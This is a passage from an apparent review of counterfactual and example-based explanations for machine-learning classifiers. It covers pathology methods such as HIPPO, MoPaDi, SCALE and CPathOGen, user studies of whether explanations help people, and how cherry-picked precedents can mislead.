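The simplest way to make a counterfactual slide is to remove some tiles from the original. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called HIPPO. Multiple-instance classifiers treat a slide as an unordered collection of tiles whose number can vary, so removing a tile leaves no gap in the input. Covering the tumour with a grey box would create an input unlike anything in the training data, and that alone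 might change the prediction.

HIPPO can also add tiles to a slide. The result is a generated counterfactual, because no patient had exactly that collection of tissue. But every tile is real, so the method avoids having a generator add features of its own.

The user can choose the tiles in three ways. Using regions that an expert has outlined tests whether the classifier relies on the medically relevant tissue. Removing the tiles with the most attention tests whether the heatmap shows which tiles the prediction depends on. The third way is an automatic search that tries removing each tile, removes the one that changes the prediction most in a chosen direction, and repeats.

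Kaczmarzyk and colleagues applied HIPPO to classifiers that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. They used CAMELYON16, a public dataset in which pathologists have outlined the tumours, so tumour tiles can be removed from one slide or added to another. A good classifier should stop detecting cancer in a cancer slide when all the tumour tiles are removed, and should detect cancer in a healthy slide when tumour tiles are added.

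The best classifiers trained on features from each of six foundation models had balanced accuracies ranging from 0.769 for RetCCL to 1.00 for UNI. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on cancer slides and healthy slides. But when the tumour tiles were removed, the UNI classifier had a specificity (the share of cancer-free slides correctly called cancer-free) of only 0.73. It still reported cancer in about a quarter of the slides that no longer contained any outlined tumour.

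One possible reason is that tissue near a tumour often looks different from tissue in a healthy lymph node. If so, the classifier had learned a real but indirect sign of cancer. Relying on this sign would be harmless if it always occurred with a tumour, but it could cause false alarms in patients whose lymph nodes have changed for another reason, a risk that the perfect score on the original slides did not reveal.

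Other classifiers had the opposite problem and were surprisingly insensitive to small tumours. Pathologists can usually spot a large tumour without help, so this matters more for screening, where the classifier has to find cancer that they could easily miss. A classifier that finds large tumours and overlooks small ones can still score well on a test set if enough of the tumours in it are large. If the hospital lets pathologists skip slides classified as healthy, they may never see the small tumours.

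Before using a classifier, a hospital could check for this fault by adding tumour tiles to healthy slides and counting how many it takes to change the prediction. For the imaginary classifier above, it would take 17. The test requires slides with outlined tumours, but a pathologist doesn't need to read any explanations.

HIPPO also showed that attention is an unreliable guide to how much a tile influences a prediction. In classifiers that predict how long patients with breast cancer or melanoma will survive, tiles with high attention sometimes had counterintuitive effects on the prediction. In classifiers that predict whether a brain tumour has a mutation in the IDH gene, HIPPO was better than attention at finding the tissue responsible for missed mutations. Immune cells inside a tumour are a known sign of a better outlook in breast cancer and melanoma, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues reassuringly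 confirmed that the survival classifiers had learned this.

*Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* used HIPPO to test classifiers that predict a genetic score for the risk that breast cancer will return. The researchers ran one test with every tile that overlapped the tumour removed, and another with only the tumour tiles kept. The tumour was both necessary and sufficient for a high-risk prediction. This is reassuring, because the score comes from genes active in the tumour.

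HIPPO can show that a region affects the prediction, but not which of its features is responsible. If removing a group of tiles changes the prediction, the reason could be the shape of the nuclei, the number of immune cells or the colour of the stain. Finding out which requires changing the tissue's appearance.

### Redrawing a tile with MoPaDi

MoPaDi (Morphing histoPathology Diffusion), which Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, published in June, redraws tiles so that they look more like another class. It combines an encoder with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. It works as follows:

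1. The encoder converts the tile into a latent vector z of 512 numbers. The program also converts the image into a noise pattern, which preserves details that z leaves out.
2. The program finds the direction d in latent space in which the classifier's score for the target class rises fastest.
3. It moves the vector in that direction, ẑ = z + 512αd, where α sets the size of the change.
4. The diffusion model draws a new tile from ẑ and the original noise pattern.
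5. The classifier scores the new tile.

For a linear classifier, d is the vector of weights, so MoPaDi takes the same route to the boundary as the straight-line solution for the fraud classifier. MoPaDi moves the latent vector, which the diffusion model has learned to turn into an image that looks like tissue. Moving the image's pixels this way would usually produce an adversarial example.

Žigutytė and colleagues used the same few values of α for every tile in a task, producing a series of images with increasingly large changes for each tile. They did not look for the smallest α that changes the class, so the last image in a series can exaggerate the change needed. For classifiers that work on whole slides, they edited the five tiles that contributed most. They scored each edited tile as though it were the only one from the patient, so a change in a tile's predicted class doesn't mean the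 slide's prediction would change.

The main example was microsatellite instability in bowel cancer, a condition in which a tumour cannot properly repair certain errors in its DNA. It affects treatment, and laboratories normally detect it with molecular tests or special stains. Classifiers can partly predict it from an ordinary slide.

This classifier was only moderately good. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unstable tumour higher than a randomly chosen stable one, was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On frozen tissue from other patients, the AUC was 0.67. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treated the edits as a way to examine the classifier rather than as evidence about the disease.

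Edits towards instability broke up the orderly glands, added mucus and immune cells, and showed the tumour growing in solid sheets. Edits in the other direction did the reverse. Three pathologists reviewed 52 series of images and identified several features that earlier medical research had linked to instability.

The colours often changed too, which raised the possibility that the classifier relied partly on differences in staining between hospitals. To check this, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each original tile x and its counterfactual x′. One, x_stain, had the original structure and the new colours. The other, x_structure, had the original colours and the new structure. If f is the classifier's raw score for instability, called a logit, the contribution of structure is

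½[f(x_structure) − f(x)] + ½[f(x′) − f(x_stain)].

The contribution of structure is the average effect of changing the structure before and after changing the stain. The contribution of stain is calculated the same way, and the two add up to the total change in score. For example, if the score is −3 for the original, −2.5 with only the new stain, 3.5 with only the new structure and 5 with both, then structure contributes ½(6.5 + 7.5) = 7 and stain contributes ½(0.5 + 1.5) = 1.

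Across 108 patients, edits towards instability raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 and stain a median of 1.1, which don't add up to 8.9 because each figure is a separate median. Edits away from instability lowered the logit by 7.6, with 6.6 from structure and 0.7 from stain.

This is fairly good evidence that the edits worked mainly by changing structure. It is weaker evidence that the classifier is insensitive to stain, because the calculation covers only the colour changes that MoPaDi made. Žigutytė and colleagues also acknowledge that the method for swapping colours may not have fully separated colour from structure.

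Three other classifiers, each using a different foundation model, also gave the edited tiles higher scores for the intended class. This suggests that the edits changed features that several classifiers use, since an adversarial example designed for one classifier might not have affected the others so consistently. But all three had learned from the same patients as the original classifier, so if unstable tumours in that group shared some irrelevant feature, all four could have learned it.

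Four raters tried to tell 150 real tiles from 150 synthetic ones, drawn from several tasks. They mistook 41.7% of the synthetic tiles for real ones. They tended to call a tile real when they were unsure, which probably raised this figure.

When MoPaDi changed one type of lung cancer into another, a few edited tiles were less convincing because they kept features that are unusual for the new type. The classifier still assigned them to that type, so those features apparently did not have to change for the prediction to change. In breast cancer, some of the tiles that contributed most to the prediction contained only muscle and a few single tumour cells. A developer might want to find out why such tiles were so important before trusting the classifier.

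### Editing a whole slide with SCALE

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) edits tiles throughout a slide and then runs the slide classifier on the result. This shows how much of the tissue has to change to alter the classifier's prediction, which editing tiles separately cannot show.

The first step is to learn a set of concepts from 141 million image tiles covering 32 cancer datasets. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input using only a few of its many units, learns 12,288 recurring visual patterns. One unit might respond to keratin and another to glands. The ten tiles that most strongly activate a unit illustrate its concept.

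For each target class, SCALE selects the concept whose attention-weighted activation differs most between that class and the original class. It moves the features of selected tiles towards the average of the concept's ten examples, and a diffusion model generates the new tissue. SCALE starts with the tiles with the most attention and works in overlapping windows, so each edit matches the tissue around it. Editing the windows separately produced visible seams.

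Qin and colleagues tested this on 134 slides from six types of cancer. The table shows how the average probability of the target class rose as SCALE edited more of each slide.

| Change | Share of tiles edited | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, healthy to tumour | about 6% | close to 1 |
| Kidney, healthy to tumour | about 25% | close to 1 |
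| Breast and lung, healthy to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | close to 1 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 50% | just above 0.5 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

Some of the differences make medical sense. Pattern 5 is the most aggressive Gleason pattern, so even a small area of it matters to a pathologist. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes some head and neck cancers. Whether it caused a tumour is a property of the whole tumour, so it is less surprising that the classifier needed changes over a wide area.

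The percentages also depend on how SCALE chooses a concept. It picks one that is more common in the target class, whether or not the classifier is known to respond to it. If many tiles must be edited before the prediction changes, the classifier may combine evidence from the whole slide, or SCALE may have chosen a concept that matters little to the classifier. Editing the same tiles towards an unrelated concept would help to show whether the chosen concept itself changed the prediction.

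Editing about 50 tiles raised the colon classifier's average tumour probability from 0.02 to 0.72, and editing about 140 raised it to 0.99. Each tile is 0.128 mm wide, so 50 tiles cover roughly 0.8 square millimetres. This resembles HIPPO's test for small tumours, except that the added tumour is synthetic. A classifier might respond more weakly to synthetic tissue than to real tissue, so this result can't replace a test with real tumour tiles.

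A stronger edit isn't always more informative. In one region of kidney tissue, raising the edit strength from 0% to 40% increased the predicted tumour probability from 0.021 to 0.999. Raising it further to 100% kept changing the tissue but hardly affected the prediction. An image at full strength would therefore show far more change than was needed to alter the prediction.

Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those from two simpler methods. In 58, they said the edited image matched the target class better than the original did.

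Both comparisons were easy for SCALE to win. In the first, one of the simpler methods edited the windows separately, which left seams, and the other often damaged the image. Beating them doesn't show that a pathologist would mistake SCALE's tissue for real tissue, a question MoPaDi's test did examine. In the second, the original image came from a different class, though the result does confirm that pathologists could recognise the intended change.

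HIPPO can produce counterfactual explanations, since a slide with its tumour removed is a close case that the classifier may put in a different class. Qin and colleagues argue that it can't because it doesn't create new images, but that definition is too narrow. HIPPO tests whether a piece of tissue affects the classifier's output, while SCALE tests the effect of changing how the tissue looks.

### Changing one property at a time with CPathOGen

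MoPaDi and SCALE edit a tile towards a different class, so one edit may change the glands, immune cells and colours together. Singhal and Rai instead use their generator, CPathOGen, to change one chosen property, and then record the classifier's prediction. If the predicted class stays the same, the edited tile is a semi-factual rather than a counterfactual.

The user controls CPathOGen with a map showing the position and type of each cell, and a list of 16 numbers describing the size, shape, texture and colour of the nuclei. To study nuclear size, for example, the user can have the program draw two tiles from the same map and starting noise, changing only the numbers for size. In tests with three programs that measure nuclei, the properties generally rose and fell as requested.

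Singhal and Rai used the tiles to test classifiers that predict the molecular subtype of a breast cancer. They changed nuclear properties and stain by one or two standard deviations in either direction. They also changed the number of immune cells, separated immune cells from tumour cells, and rotated the image by multiples of 90 degrees. The table shows how often each change altered a tile's predicted subtype.

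| Change | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain brightness | 39% | 37% | 35% |
| Rotation | 29% | 15% | 15% |
| Larger or smaller nuclei | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| More or less irregular nuclei | 40% | 31% | 34% |
| Number of immune cells | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| Separation of immune and tumour cells | 25% | 20% | 24% |

The classifiers used features from the encoders ResNet-50, CTransPath and UNI2-h. The UNI2-h classifier was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.87, but stain brightness still changed more than a third of its predictions.

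The rotation results are the clearest sign of a fault, because tissue on a slide has no right way up. The stain results are harder to interpret, because CPathOGen's colour controls may affect both the brightness that depends on how the laboratory prepared the slide and the unusually dark nuclei that are a real sign of cancer. All these predictions are for single tiles. A prediction for a patient averages many tiles and would probably change less often, unless the whole slide had the same unusual stain.

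MoPaDi found that stain contributed little when its edits changed a prediction, while CPathOGen found that changing the stain alone often had a large effect. These results don't contradict each other, because the classifiers and diseases were different. Both could be true even of a single classifier, since the edit that changes a prediction most efficiently may leave the stain almost untouched, although the prediction would change substantially if a laboratory altered the stain. Checking whether a classifier will work at another hospital therefore requires changing the stain deliberately.

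CPathOGen has limits of its own. Properties outside its controls may change by accident, and pathologists have not yet assessed its images.

### What a realistic edit can prove

If the classifier's output changes when it receives an edited tile, the edit as a whole caused the change, even if it looks strange. Anyone can check this by running the classifier again. A realistic edit makes it more likely that the classifier would respond the same way to real tissue, and it lets a pathologist describe the edit in medical terms.

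Innani and colleagues separate these two requirements. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist form a medically meaningful understanding. An edit that changed only the background colour could have causal validity without causability, and it would still be useful to a developer because it would expose a shortcut. An edit that added textbook signs of disease might help a pathologist but lack causal validity, if the classifier was responding to something else that changed at the same time.

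Meeting both requirements does not show that the classifier has learned what causes the disease or reliably indicates it. For example, unstable bowel tumours often contain many immune cells, and MoPaDi's edits added such cells. A classifier that called every inflamed tumour unstable could produce similar edits, which pathologists would recognise as typical, but it would misclassify stable tumours with inflammation. MoPaDi's classifier had a moderate AUC, so convincing edits can come from a classifier that makes many mistakes.

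A 2026 study by Dawood and colleagues, reported in Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology*, provides direct evidence that this kind of problem is common. The study examined classifiers that predict molecular properties from slides. They often relied on features that merely tended to occur together with the property, and their accuracy often fell among patients in whom the two did not occur together. Dawood and colleagues concluded that such classifiers cannot yet replace molecular tests but may help decide which patients to test first. An edit can suggest which accompanying feature a classifier relies on, but only data from patients without that feature can show how much harm that reliance does.

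Of the studies with pathologists described here, only Cai and colleagues' measured diagnostic accuracy while participants used the tool, and it tested image search rather than explanations of a classifier. The reviews of MoPaDi's and SCALE's images measured whether pathologists could recognise the edits and whether they found them realistic. Žigutytė and colleagues say an important next step is to compare counterfactuals with heatmaps, to find out whether counterfactuals make expert review more efficient. A fair test would need to include slides that the classifier gets wrong, since those are where an explanation could prevent a misdiagnosis.

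## Do people understand or decide better with these explanations?

Explanations of past alerts might help a fraud analyst predict which payments the classifier will flag, notice when it is wrong, or decide which payments are fraud. The analyst might also just like the explanations. Most experiments measure only one or two of these four outcomes, and an explanation that does well on one can do badly on another. The controlled experiments with fraud analysts tested feature attributions, and most of the studies with pathologists collected opinions. Much of the evidence about similar examples and counterfactuals therefore comes from simpler tasks, usually with students or volunteers.

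### Explaining a failed guess

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of example in an experiment with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a neural network tries to guess what it is. Some users saw other people's drawings of the thing they were trying to draw, such as an avocado, while others saw similar drawings of other things, such as pears or potatoes.

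According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), the examples made a difference only when the network guessed wrong. In those cases, users who saw drawings from the intended class felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Drawings from other classes did not reliably have these effects. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

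Jin and colleagues describe this as a comparison between similar examples and counterfactual examples, but the labels nearly swap when the network guesses wrong. Suppose it mistakes a user's drawing of an avocado for a pear. A correctly recognised drawing of a pear is then a similar example, because it has the same predicted class as the user's drawing. A correctly recognised avocado has a different predicted class, so it is a counterfactual if it is close enough to the user's drawing. The result may therefore show that people whose drawing was misrecognised want to see what the network would have recognised correctly. It doesn't show that people prefer similar examples.

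The experiment measured how well people felt they understood the network, not whether they could predict its guesses. If people think a system is more capable just after it has failed, the explanation may have misled them. *Comparables XAI* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that examples from other classes are better at revealing an AI system's limitations. A developer looking for faults might therefore prefer these examples, even though they impressed users less.

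### Learning to predict the classifier

Warren, Keane and Byrne ran an experiment to test whether counterfactuals help people learn how a system behaves. Warren and colleagues describe it in their paper on "better" counterfactuals. A simulated AI system predicted whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used five features: weight, gender, units drunk, time spent drinking, and whether the person had a full stomach.

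Participants first predicted the outcome for 40 drinkers. After each answer they saw the system's prediction, and some also saw a counterfactual or a causal explanation. They then predicted the outcome for 40 new drinkers without explanations or feedback. People who saw counterfactuals were more accurate than those who saw no explanations. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson note in *Cases are King* that the counterfactuals were only slightly more effective than the causal explanations.

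Almost all the improvement between the two phases came from gender and stomach fullness, which each had only two values. Accuracy did not improve for weight, units or time. Warren and colleagues therefore recommend turning numbers into categories. In the fraud example, the bank would say the classifier would not have flagged the payment if the amount had been "normal" instead of "high". An analyst could remember this more easily than a fall from 1.6 to 0.8, but would no longer know where the boundary is.

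The experiment gives only indirect support for this recommendation. Feature type and explanation had independent effects, so people may learn two-valued features more easily whether or not they see counterfactuals. A direct test would explain the same feature to one group with numbers and to another with categories.

Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. One group saw examples of past situations in which the app had given the same advice or different advice. A second group saw rules much like counterfactuals, for example that the app advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. A third group saw no explanations.

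After this training, the 45 participants predicted the app's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. Neither the rules nor the examples significantly improved their predictions. Only the rules helped them name the deciding factor. The same was true of payments A and B in the fraud example.

### Does it help to control the counterfactuals?

Some tools let users choose which features a counterfactual may change. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 64 students, most of whom knew little or nothing about explainable AI. The classifier used five features, three of which affected the outcome. They were labelled only A to E so that nobody could guess their effects from general knowledge.

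Participants had half an hour to explore ten cases. Each time they clicked a button, the program generated ten counterfactuals for the chosen case, and they could click as often as they liked. For one group, the program treated all features equally. For another, it randomly changed how readily each feature could vary and sometimes excluded features. The third group controlled these settings with sliders. Everyone then took a test on which features mattered, how the classifier would label new cases, and which changes would reverse its decision.

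| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User-controlled settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Giving people control did not significantly improve their test scores or satisfaction. People with sliders explored more than those with fixed settings, but they were more frustrated than either of the other groups. They also rated their understanding lower than the group with fixed settings did, although the two groups did about equally well on the test. Self-ratings alone would therefore have misled a tool's designers about how well people understood the classifier.

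With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The classifier was also simple, and scores were high in every group, which left little room for improvement. All three groups saw counterfactuals, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have learned without them.

Kölmel and colleagues cite two experiments that found benefits from richer explanations. Bove and colleagues (2023) found that people understood loan decisions better when they could explore several counterfactuals instead of one. Suffian and colleagues (2025) found that counterfactuals improved understanding, satisfaction and trust more when users could give feedback on them.

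These results may be compatible with the KIT experiment. Kölmel and colleagues argue that in many earlier studies, the people with an interactive tool also received more information. At KIT, every group could generate as many counterfactuals as it wanted. The difference in results may therefore come from the amount of information people see rather than their control over it. A bank could start by offering several counterfactuals by default, which would be cheaper than building sliders.

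### Spotting errors and making decisions

Showing people similar examples can make a classifier's mistakes seem more reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes two experiments with 349 people on a neural network that classified handwritten digits. Some participants saw similar examples supplied by a twin system of the kind Kenny and Keane developed. They judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct than the other participants did.

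If the network reads an untidy 4 as a 9, and the tool shows a similar-looking 9 from the training data, the mistake seems understandable. Sometimes that is the right reaction, because the digit is ambiguous. But a person who has to correct the network's errors still needs to notice that the digit is a 4.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, ran two experiments with 349 people and varied the network's error rate from 3% to 60%. Examples affected only how people perceived errors, not their trust in the system or satisfaction with it. Trust fell once the network made errors in more than about 4% of cases, so a classifier's error rate may matter more for trust than whether it shows examples.

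Chen, Liao and colleagues measured decisions in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) and got a more encouraging result. Their 26 participants judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions an online biography described. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again while thinking aloud, this time with a model's prediction and an explanation.

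For half of the cases, the explanation was feature scores from LIME. For the other half, it was the two nearest training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. Chen and colleagues chose the cases so that the model was right on 10 of the 16, or 62.5%. The table shows how often people decided correctly. The last two columns come from adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues report.

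| Task | What people saw | All cases | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Case only | 61.1% | 73% | 41% |
| Income | Prediction and feature scores | 60.6% | 86% | 18% |
| Income | Prediction and two neighbours | 71.1% | 91% | 38% |
| Profession | Case only | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
| Profession | Prediction and feature scores | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
| Profession | Prediction and two neighbours | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |

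People often accepted the model's wrong predictions when they saw feature scores. When they saw neighbours instead, they did about as well on those cases as they had done alone and still benefited from the model when it was right, so they were more accurate overall than either the model or people working alone.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the model's past mistakes. When the model was wrong about a case, people decided correctly 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both neighbours, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both. In this sample, whenever the model was wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the case. B could similarly warn a fraud analyst of a likely error, but only if the tool includes misclassified training cases.

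People also learned from the content of the neighbours. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as the biographies of two neighbours, both professors. Feature scores could interfere with such reasoning. Another participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less".

Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and the gain from neighbours over working alone was clearly significant only for professions. The experiment also had no condition that showed the model's prediction without an explanation, so it cannot separate the benefit of the neighbours from that of the prediction. It does show that people did better with neighbours than with feature scores.

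The third reason is that the experiment contained a larger share of model errors than ordinary test data, where the models were right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for professions. Suppose people had seen correct and incorrect predictions in these ordinary proportions, and had handled each kind as well as they did in the experiment. They would have decided correctly about 81% and 76% of the time with neighbours, and about 73% on both tasks with feature scores. Neighbours would still have helped more than feature scores, but people using them would have done barely better than the model alone.

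In the second half of the insulin experiment, another 45 people used a version of the app that was right only two-thirds of the time, and feedback during training showed them when it was wrong. People followed the app's advice more often when it came with examples than when it came without an explanation, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions.

The content of the examples may explain the difference. In the insulin experiment, the sample explanation described two past days on which the app's advice had proved correct. Examples like these make the system look reliable. Chen and colleagues' participants saw whichever two cases were nearest, including the model's mistakes. If so, whether to show how similar examples turned out matters more than whether to show the examples at all.

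Studies conflict on how well examples help people judge a model's predictions. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature scores at helping people judge when to rely on a model. They also cite studies in which examples helped people notice errors, usually because the examples looked unlike the case in question. These studies used different tasks, data and rules for choosing examples, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

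### Which explanations do people like?

Gates and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues in which a similar case convinced people far more than a rule did. Doyle and colleagues later tested past cases chosen to lie closer to the decision boundary. People preferred these to the nearest cases for hospital decisions about bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for two other tasks, one of them about blood alcohol.

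Gates and colleagues tested whether people also want to see a counterfactual. They showed 89 people 12 predictions about whether a drinker was over the legal limit, each with the most similar past case. Some explanations also listed the similarities and differences in a table or in sentences, and others added the nearest unlike neighbour as a counterfactual.

Gates and colleagues found that adding the unlike neighbour to the similar case made explanations less convincing and reduced trust, each by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They had expected it to help people see how far the similar case applied. Average ratings were still positive.

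This may not count against the unlike neighbour, because about half the predictions were wrong and the participants didn't know which. A person who saw similar cases on both sides of the limit had good reason to trust the system less. Testing whether the extra case helped would have required checking whether ratings fell more for wrong predictions than for right ones. Doyle and colleagues had found that an unlike neighbour was useful when people thought a recommendation was wrong, but made little difference overall.

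Preferences also depend on what people are trying to do. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations for a smart home, such as why a lamp had turned on. Participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem. The smart home followed fixed rules rather than using a trained classifier, and the sample was very small. But a similar split seems likely between an analyst with a queue of alerts and a customer who wants a payment approved.

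### Does expertise explain the differences?

Expertise could explain some of the conflicting results, but Ford and Keane (2022) say there is very little hard evidence on whether people with different levels of domain knowledge understand explanations differently. They studied this question using similar examples as explanations for a network that classified images of written numbers.

Expertise in machine learning is different from expertise in the task. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had used machine learning often or considered themselves experts in it, but they weren't experts on incomes. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of participants' backgrounds, though 26 people are too few to rule one out. In Gates and colleagues' experiment, 90% of participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Gates and colleagues suggest that an unlike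 neighbour might be more useful in a field that requires expertise, because experts could use it to work out where the boundary lies.

Experts may also need explanations less. Chen and colleagues' participants often ignored the model when they had a strong opinion, and looked more closely at the explanation when they didn't. One participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay dismissed a prediction immediately. A fraud analyst with years of experience might do the same, so a gain among volunteers is weak evidence that professionals would benefit too.

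Differences in what researchers measured explain more of the conflict. In the insulin experiment, examples made people more likely to follow advice without significantly improving their decisions. At KIT, the groups differed in how well they thought they understood the classifier but not in how well they did on the test. Reporting only one of the two results from either experiment would be misleading.

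### Do automatic measures match people's ratings?

Researchers usually compare methods for generating counterfactuals without testing them with users. Warren and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 methods in which only about 20% of the papers included any user test, and about 7% tested a specific aspect of the method. The rest relied on automatic measures, such as the number of features changed. Relying on these measures would be reasonable if they predicted what people think of the counterfactuals or learn from them.

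Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They used prototype-guided search to generate counterfactuals for classifiers of mushrooms (edible or poisonous), obesity levels and heart disease. They selected 85 counterfactuals that covered a wide range of scores on seven automatic measures.

Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 participants online, and each rated 12 of the counterfactuals. Participants judged whether the classifier's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Answers to the five questions were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into a single score.

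The seven measures were:

- sparsity, the number of features changed;
- proximity, the total size of the changes;
- closeness, the average distance to the five nearest training cases;
- diversity, which here measures how unrelated the changed features are;
- the oracle score, which is high if a second classifier agrees that the counterfactual belongs to the new class;
- the trust score of the counterfactual;
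- completeness, the share of the most important features, by SHAP value, that the counterfactual changes.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, and the correlation was modest (r = 0.31, p = 0.004). The trust score accounted for less than 10% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six measures were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

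In the fraud example, the generated payment at (0.8, 0.8) is 0.51 from the nearest legitimate payment, C, and 1.00 from the nearest fraud, A, so its trust score is about 2. The payment at (1.6, −0.4), which changes only the novelty, is 1.14 from C and 1.32 from A, so its trust score is 1.15. Liedeker and colleagues average the distances to three cases in each class instead of using the nearest one.

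The overall figures combine datasets with different results. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score had positive correlations (0.37 to 0.52), which suggests a preference for more detail. For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with any rating.

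The direction of these results is unclear. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, a positive correlation means that people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores, and the preferences for the mushroom and obesity datasets would be the opposite of those reported. Either way, the correlations are weak overall and differ between datasets.

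Combining the measures didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict ratings from every combination of the seven measures. Even the best kind, random forests, did worse on average than guessing the mean rating. The best combination for predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations accounted for a third of the variation. But it was the best of 127 combinations tried on only 25 counterfactuals, so luck may have played a part.

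The study was too small to detect weak relationships within a dataset. It also used only one method, which always pulls counterfactuals towards typical cases of the new class. Counterfactuals from different methods can vary much more than those from a single method. People might easily notice the difference between changing one feature and changing fifteen, even if they don't care whether a counterfactual changes two or three.

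These results weaken rankings like the one in which NICE did well. NICE's speed and coverage don't depend on people's opinions, but its high ranks for sparsity and proximity aren't evidence that people would prefer its explanations. The same is true of the unchanged neighbour's high rank for plausibility. Brughmans and colleagues measured plausibility partly by the distance to the five nearest training cases, which had almost no overall correlation with people's ratings in Liedeker and colleagues' study.

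*Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) collected ratings of counterfactuals from more than 200 people and used them to train and test language models that predict such ratings. This could reduce the need for human raters when comparing methods on qualities such as feasibility and completeness. But the ratings measure what people think of an explanation, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would not show whether the explanation helps people.

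Plausibility is one example of why this matters. In a 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, cited by Liedeker and colleagues, people learned an abstract task better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones that a program had kept close to real data. In the fraud example, the point at (0.8, 0.8) shows the effect of the amount alone. C is more plausible but also differs in novelty, which could make the classifier harder to learn. In a familiar task, people might instead dismiss an implausible counterfactual before learning anything from it.

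## How can these explanations mislead, and what has been done about it?

An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. Payment A was a fraud that resembled the query case, but a reader shown this example may not know that the bank left out payment B. Lowering the amount to just under 0.8 would have prevented the flag, but a reader told this may not know that the bank retrained the classifier a day later.

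### Choosing a convenient precedent

A bank that wants to defend the flag can show A and leave out B without inventing anything, either by setting *k* to 1 or by keeping only confirmed frauds. A bank that wants to cast doubt on the flag can measure distance by the classifier's score, which makes B the nearest case. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether the bank chose these settings before or after looking at the cases.

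It is usually easy to find one past example that supports a classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier flags a payment as fraud, and 10% of similar past payments were frauds. The chance that the 20 most similar include at least one fraud is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Showing only that fraud would hide that about nine in ten similar payments were legitimate.

*Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) cites the insulin experiment as evidence that examples can persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. The best safeguard is probably to fix the distance, the filter and *k* before any case arrives, and to show how many neighbours had each outcome, including those that count against the prediction.

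### Does resemblance justify a decision?

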